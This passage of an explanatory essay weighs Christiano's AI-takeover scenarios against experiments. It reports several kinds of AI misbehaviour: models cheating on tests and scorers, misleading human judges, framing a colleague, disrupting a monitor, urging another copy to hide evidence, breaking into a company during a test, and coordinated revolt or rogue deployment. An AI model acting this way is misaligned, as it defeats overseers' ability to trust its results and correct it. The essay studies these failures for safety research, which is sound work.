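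Accidents might also leave people less able to respond. Martin sketches a future in which an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible decisions and autonomous weapons attack cities before being destroyed. Each disaster weakens the institutions that have to deal with the next, until AI takes over a badly damaged society. The AI could be less capable than in Christiano's story and still take over. People might see every one of these disasters coming and still fail to stop them, so this future is closer to Christiano's best guess than to a world in which every report looks perfect.

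### What Christiano added in 2023

In his later talk on misalignment and takeover, Christiano combined machines that seek a high reward, as in Part I, with machines that hide goals of their own, as in Part II. He found both plausible and thought the two together made a takeover more plausible than either did alone.

He described a range of ways a system could earn a reward it didn't deserve. It might flatter the person judging it, write code that passes simple tests by a trick, or create false logs to hide errors. It might take over a server to keep investigators from finding out what happened. In the most extreme case, all the systems might disempower humanity together, so that nobody could later lower their scores.

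Christiano didn't expect people to see machines move steadily along this range. A system that disables a server and gets caught receives a low reward, so in terms of reward the attempt was a mistake. Like Cotra, he found it unclear whether such mistakes would teach a system to behave well or only to avoid detection.

The talk also fills a gap in the story by explaining how machines might act together without a shared plan. Christiano compared them to people deciding whether to join a revolt. As long as a takeover would fail, each system does best by behaving well, because other systems would oppose or report it if it didn't. If enough of them would take part, joining becomes the better choice for all of them at once. A war might trigger this change by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. A few strange failures might also trigger it by convincing other systems that people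 were losing control.

Ngo had questioned this kind of joint failure in 2019. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have a reason to police one another. He added that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at the same moment, but that this doesn't make it likely to happen. Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power around the same time without especially strong coordination. Ngo thought such coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

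Christiano thought small local failures could provide excellent evidence. Some systems might aim only to control their own computer for 30 seconds, and people could study what they did. But if developers just trained systems not to do this, the systems might learn that any misbehaviour would have to be big enough to succeed. That training could remove the small failures and the warnings they gave.

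In the talk, a takeover depends less on faithful generalisation, because systems that pursue good ratings and systems that pursue something else could join the same revolt. It still requires many of the most capable systems to go wrong in similar ways, since the others could stop them if only a few did.

Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their plausibility at "tens of percent". If the problem was real, he expected fairly compelling demonstrations in the lab first. He was less sure that people would act on them. He said he would love to see people give up on language models if one threatened to murder a user's family, but he didn't think the world was on that track.

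### The price of detail

Every detail that a story adds makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Christiano put the April 2021 story at about the 10th to 20th percentile for the difficulty of alignment, the competence of society and the badness of the outcome. If these conditions are independent of one another, the chance that all three hold is between

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

and

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

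or 0.1% to 0.8%. If the story's assumption that inner alignment is a small problem counts as a fourth independent condition with the same odds, the range falls to between 0.01% and 0.16%.

The conditions are probably not independent, since difficult alignment makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes one less likely. If only difficulty and competence are independent, both conditions hold in 1% to 4% of futures. If half of those futures end as badly as the story, the overall probability is 0.5% to 2%. If only one in twenty does, it is 0.05% to 0.2%. However the conditions are related, the overall probability can't be higher than that of the least likely condition.

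Even these figures are too high for the exact story, because they include every future in which alignment is at least this hard, society at least this competent and the outcome at least this bad. Most of those futures will not include the Ponzi scheme, the bargain over a city or the seizure of the world's cameras. Christiano had already written in Part II of the 2019 account that any precise vision of a catastrophe would necessarily be very unlikely.

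None of this is an estimate of how likely people are to lose control to machines that pursue measurable goals. That could happen in many ways, and a hundred stories with a probability of 0.1% each would have a combined probability of 10% if no two could happen at once. The unusual competence in the April 2021 story makes that story less likely, because most societies Christiano could imagine would do worse. But a society that did worse would usually be more likely to lose control.

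Christiano's overall estimate was accordingly much higher. He told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that people succeed. The detailed story could account for only a small part of this loss, because at a probability of 0.8% it would reduce the expected value of the future by less than one percentage point, even if the events it describes destroyed everything of value.

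### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had also asked 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations which kinds of AI catastrophe they expected, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) describes the results. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and divided 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

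On average, they gave 18% to Part I of the 2019 account and 16% to Part II. They also gave 16% to a scenario that *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* calls "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. War and misuse of AI together received 26%, and other scenarios 25%. The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

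Respondents disagreed more than these averages suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but the median total for Part I, Part II and sudden superintelligence was 50%. This can happen when people favour different scenarios. If three researchers each put 50% on a different one of three scenarios and nothing on the other two, the median for every scenario is zero, but each researcher's total is 50%.

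The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenarios also overlapped, and the definition of a catastrophe was very broad. As Filan pointed out in the comments, the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* advises readers to treat the results cautiously.

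The survey took place eight months before Christiano published the April 2021 story, so respondents gave no probability for that story or for the seizure of the sensors. It does suggest that, by 2020, researchers took the gradual failure in Part I about as seriously as a sudden takeover by one machine. 69% of respondents said they gave the sudden takeover a lower probability than they had in their first year in the field.

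## Experiments on systems trained against imperfect checks

The April 2021 story assumes that machines learn to make results look good, that they keep seeking good ratings in situations their training never covered, and that repairs teach them to avoid getting caught. Researchers have tested parts of this on real systems. They have found many systems that learn to make results look good, but little sign that these systems seek a good rating in hindsight. Repairs have worked better than the story suggests, at least for failures that people can recognise.

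### Learning to look good

In 2017, researchers used human ratings to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system instead learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like a successful grasp, so the raters gave it high scores. A second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use the case to argue that human feedback removes only the most obvious flaws in a reward.

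In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a standard method to train two small language models on scores meant to imitate human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers then asked people to judge the work and compared their verdicts with the right answers.

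Thirty-five people judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced the work before or after the training.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong work they approved, before and after |
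|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; imitated ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions; imitated ratings from a public chatbot site | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. In the worst case, the judges were wrong about 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs written after the training than on those written before it, so they hadn't become careless.

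The question-answering model still invented evidence after the training, but its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the judges relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to see.

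When Wen and colleagues trained models on the right answers instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect score, not the training method itself, caused the problem.

The judges had a time limit, though, and the right answers came from people without one, so a patient reader could have found the mistakes. The researchers also partly built in the overlap between training and judging by rewarding programs that passed two easy tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with easy tests. Other teams would need to find a similar effect in other models before anyone could treat its size as typical.

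Larger models also cheat on automatic checks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 doing this on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was asked to write a very fast program, and it wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scoring system had already worked out, then returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

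METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large collection of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in another collection, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. On one task, o3 cheated in every run.

Ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't explain the cheating. After o3 made one plan to cheat, the evaluators asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. On a task that the evaluators described as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

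METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though people could earn money for a high score. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late. The model may have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome, and the story about the scientists was somewhat contrived. But METR's two methods for finding cheating each missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

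### A score that depends on how people count

By June 2026, a model's measured ability could change by a factor of more than 20 depending on how evaluators counted cheating. METR usually measures ability by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't measure how long the model itself can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

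METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of a secret set of tests.

| How the evaluators counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, which is the normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
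| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time human work. Excluding the cheating had removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

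All three figures still count undetected cheating as success. The evaluators could inspect each suspicious attempt and decide whether it broke the rules, but they still couldn't say how capable the model was. People in the April 2021 story have a harder problem, because they can no longer tell which good results to suspect.

OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

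Models from companies other than OpenAI also do this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes the report's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

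These results support the story's account of its early accidents. Developers reward systems for output that passes a check, and some systems learn to pass it without doing the work. The results don't show that such systems would deceive a client for years, since most of this cheating took place within a single task and was fairly easy to see once someone looked.

### What kind of goal did the systems learn?

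To tell whether a system seeks a good hindsight rating, cares about its own training signal or has an unrelated goal, researchers have to watch what it does when these goals would lead to different actions.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in its own training. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), those models went on to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with coding. Outsiders couldn't examine the models or the details of their training, so the paper's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to reproduce the finding with four models that anyone can download.

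The team gave the models programming problems whose scoring system had three known weaknesses. In one version, the instructions described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them. In another, the instructions gave no hints, but the models had earlier trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described ways to exploit these weaknesses. The researchers then rewarded the models for passing the tests.

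All four models learned to cheat under most training settings when the instructions included the tricks. With only the invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misconduct was much less consistent than cheating.

Golechha and colleagues measured misconduct with six tests and averaged the results. In one test, a model had the chance to frame a colleague, and in another, to disrupt a system that was monitoring it. Among the models trained on the documents alone, the highest average was 12.8%. Most of that came from the framing test, where the model framed the colleague in 65% of cases. It averaged 2.4% on the other five tests.

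The cause is also uncertain. For comparison, the team trained the same model on the same problems with the weaknesses removed, and its behavior also got slightly worse, which made the effect of cheating harder to isolate. Two of the models had already become worse after reading the documents, before they received any reward for cheating, which Anthropic hadn't seen in its own model. When the team accidentally ran a combined version of the experiment, one model's misconduct fell.

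Framing a colleague doesn't raise a score on a programming problem. A system that generalised faithfully would do it only to protect its record, and one that cared about its training signal would have even less reason. The spread from cheating to other misconduct is therefore closest, though only loosely, to the third kind of generalisation, in which a system ends up with aims unrelated to its ratings. In the story, such a system behaves well in training so that it can use its power later, whereas these models cheated openly and showed no long-term plan. They better fit Turner's picture, in which training strengthens a collection of habits that may show up in unexpected places.

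The cheating that METR saw in 2025 doesn't fit faithful generalisation well either. METR's evaluators could read o3's intentions in its output, and o3 sometimes explained the trick in code comments. A machine that wanted people, on reflection, to approve of its work would have hidden the trick or done the task honestly. o3 behaved as if only the automatic score counted, much as the story's financial adviser does before its first repair.

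GPT-5.6 Sol was a little more careful. According to METR, OpenAI's own incident reports included attempts by the model to tell another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. This is closer to the story, where what people find out later matters to the system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A system that cares about its score would do this, but so would one that wants a good rating in hindsight, since it would also study whoever was going to judge it.

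None of these systems was trained the way the story describes. Most of their scores arrived within hours, and nobody corrected them years later. The evidence therefore mostly leaves faithful generalisation untested rather than refuting it.

A direct test would train agents on ratings that people later revise, then offer them a trick that would raise their immediate score but that people were bound to discover and condemn. An agent that generalised faithfully would refuse. An agent that cared only about the number reaching its own computer would accept, as long as the later correction never reached that computer. An agent with an unrelated goal would decide based on what it stood to gain. Researchers could also offer a trick that people would never discover, which should tempt the first two agents but not an honest one.

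### What a penalty for cheating teaches

In March 2025, OpenAI published a study of training that penalises a model for showing an intention to cheat in the notes it writes while it works. According to METR's summary, such training can sometimes lead a model to cheat in cleverer ways that are harder for a monitor to detect.

A system can behave differently under evaluation without scheming. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. Because selection kept the organisms that passed the experimenters' evaluations, they evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resume it afterwards.

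A monitor's records can make such a change look like progress. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of crude cheating and 10% of subtle cheating. If a model cheats crudely in 20% of its runs, the monitor flags 18% of all runs. After training against the monitor, the model still cheats in 20% of its runs but always subtly, so the monitor flags only 2% of all runs, and cheating appears to the developers to have fallen by almost nine tenths.

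METR took some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that since OpenAI could catch and report these faults, it would probably also catch more worrying ones, such as systematically pursuing power. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that outsiders can't settle the matter with a test shortly before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

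This reasoning is awkward for developers, because if they treat many incidents as a sign of openness and few as a sign of concealment, no record can reassure anyone. They can avoid this problem by looking at what made the number fall. A developer that removed the weaknesses from its tasks has a better explanation for a fall than one that trained its model against the monitor's alarms.

In 2025, METR recommended the first approach, in which developers use a monitor to find cheating and then repair the scoring program so that the trick no longer works, without punishing the model. This is harder because people have to understand each trick, but the model gets no reward for fooling the monitor. METR also considers it good practice that OpenAI does not train models on what they write in their reasoning, since this puts less pressure on the models to hide their intentions.

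A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise it directly. In some of the UK institute's experiments, a model tried to solve the problem honestly in its reasoning and then cheated, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed. Golechha and colleagues found this more often when training kept the model closer to its original behaviour, but they didn't claim to know why.

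### Automated repair in 2026

The best evidence against the story's account of repairs comes from AI systems that repair other AI systems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help, and tests it on flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak, a disguised request meant to get past a model's safeguards.

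A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) studied whether Claude could do research on how to supervise models cleverer than their supervisors. Anthropic reported that the automated researchers made progress but also gamed their score in ways nobody had foreseen. It concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having ideas to designing tests that a system can work towards without exploiting them.

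A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures:

- flattery (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief)
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- unsupported claims
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- exploiting a flawed reward
- concealing uncertainty

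For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and saw the resulting scores. The agents shared their findings and tried again.

The researchers took several precautions against empty improvements. They scored each failure on three to five public tests. On each test, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

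(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the distance to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which drops sharply if any one share is small. If a method closed 80% of the distance on two tests and 5% on a third, the ordinary average would be 55%, but the geometric mean would be about 32%.

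The agents never saw the examples in the tests. The researchers also held back one extra test for each failure and did not tell the agents it existed. They rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures, and the best-scoring method for each also improved results on the hidden test. Methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in nearly all conversations in which another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure.

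In the story, repairing a machine teaches it what people will detect. If these models had learned only that, they should have improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. When Chen and colleagues had the agents work towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to new situations. Using several different tests worked much better, which gives some support to the story's strategy of continually adding different sensors.

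The study also provides some evidence on whether only human insight can extend what people can check. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the automated researchers' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Automated researchers that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own.

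People still chose which ten failures to measure, inspected the tests by hand, and held some of the tests out. The agents were very good at raising scores on those tests, but it remains unclear whether they could have noticed a failure that nobody had listed.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached 65% on a behavioural test covering all ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples.

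### What the repairs could have missed

All ten of the chosen methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, and five lowered the score on the general ability check by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed, because with only 200 questions the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

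The automated researchers also cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%) for it. Most of these agents had just retested the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Ten had copied the format of a test into their training data while trying to evade the monitor, and eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating that the monitor caught.

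The monitor and the agents it watched both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If they shared a blind spot, the monitor would miss some cases and the 2.4% would be too low. In the conversations that tested the main results, one Claude model both invented the situations and graded the replies. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that a system that pursued reward more strongly might tamper with the scoring itself.

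Arcadia Impact had trouble even understanding what such agents had done. In three case studies, each run produced a couple of hundred proposed changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with wrong impressions. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and it was hard to predict when they would. The scores also often didn't measure what mattered in the task.

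*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* takes these worries further.

This 2026 paper argues that when people can't judge research reliably, agents under pressure to satisfy reviewers will mainly make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Those mistakes may not resemble human ones, and some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate. Agents that share training data and internal settings may also make the same mistakes, so people may become falsely confident when many results agree.

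### Were the ten failures ones that people could recognise?

The study could hardly have worked without measurable failures, so Chen and colleagues included a failure only if public tests for it existed. Before including a test, they manually reviewed about 25 of its examples and 25 replies. People could score even deception, because the tests compared what a model said under pressure with what it said otherwise.

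The people who ran the study also knew the answers to the tests they hid from the agents. None of the ten failures resembled the undetectable theft in the vault example.

The results are therefore compatible with the April 2021 story, in which people also repair every failure they can recognise. But they count against the more pessimistic view that any repair merely hides bad behaviour. For these models and failures, training against several tests at once seems to have changed behaviour in situations the tests didn't cover.

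Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as the first problem their method can't solve, because without a test, an agent has no score to improve. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, since each attempt would take much longer to judge. They didn't check whether their repairs would survive long further training on other tasks, so a company that repaired a model and then trained it hard to earn money might undo the repair.

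Researchers can study unrecognisable failures by staging them, as Redwood's benchmarks for sensor tampering do, but a detector that works on staged failures may not work on natural ones. One detection method based on a model's internal activity was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and the method did little better than guessing.

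### What nobody seems to have tested

There appears to be no experiment in which many AI systems jointly corrupt a society's records over several years. Chen and colleagues ran their longest trials for a week, and most of METR's tasks take a skilled person a day or less. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together in large numbers, but only for days, and investigators could later read much of what they had written to each other.

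Some elements of these stories exist separately. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. That is still very far from replacing what the world's cameras show, which would require agents to pursue compatible goals for years, through many changes of model, while other agents had every opportunity to report them.

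Researchers could test a small version of this failure by putting many agents in charge of a simulated town, with simulated cameras, auditors and police, and scoring them only on what the records showed. The researchers would keep a true record of the town that no agent could access. They could then see whether the agents improved the town or its records, whether honest agents exposed the others, and whether later corrections to the scores made joint deception more or less common.

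Such a test would reveal much more about the machines than about people. The story also depends on how voters, generals and investors respond to years of good news, and on whether anyone keeps an independent record, which the experimenters would always have.
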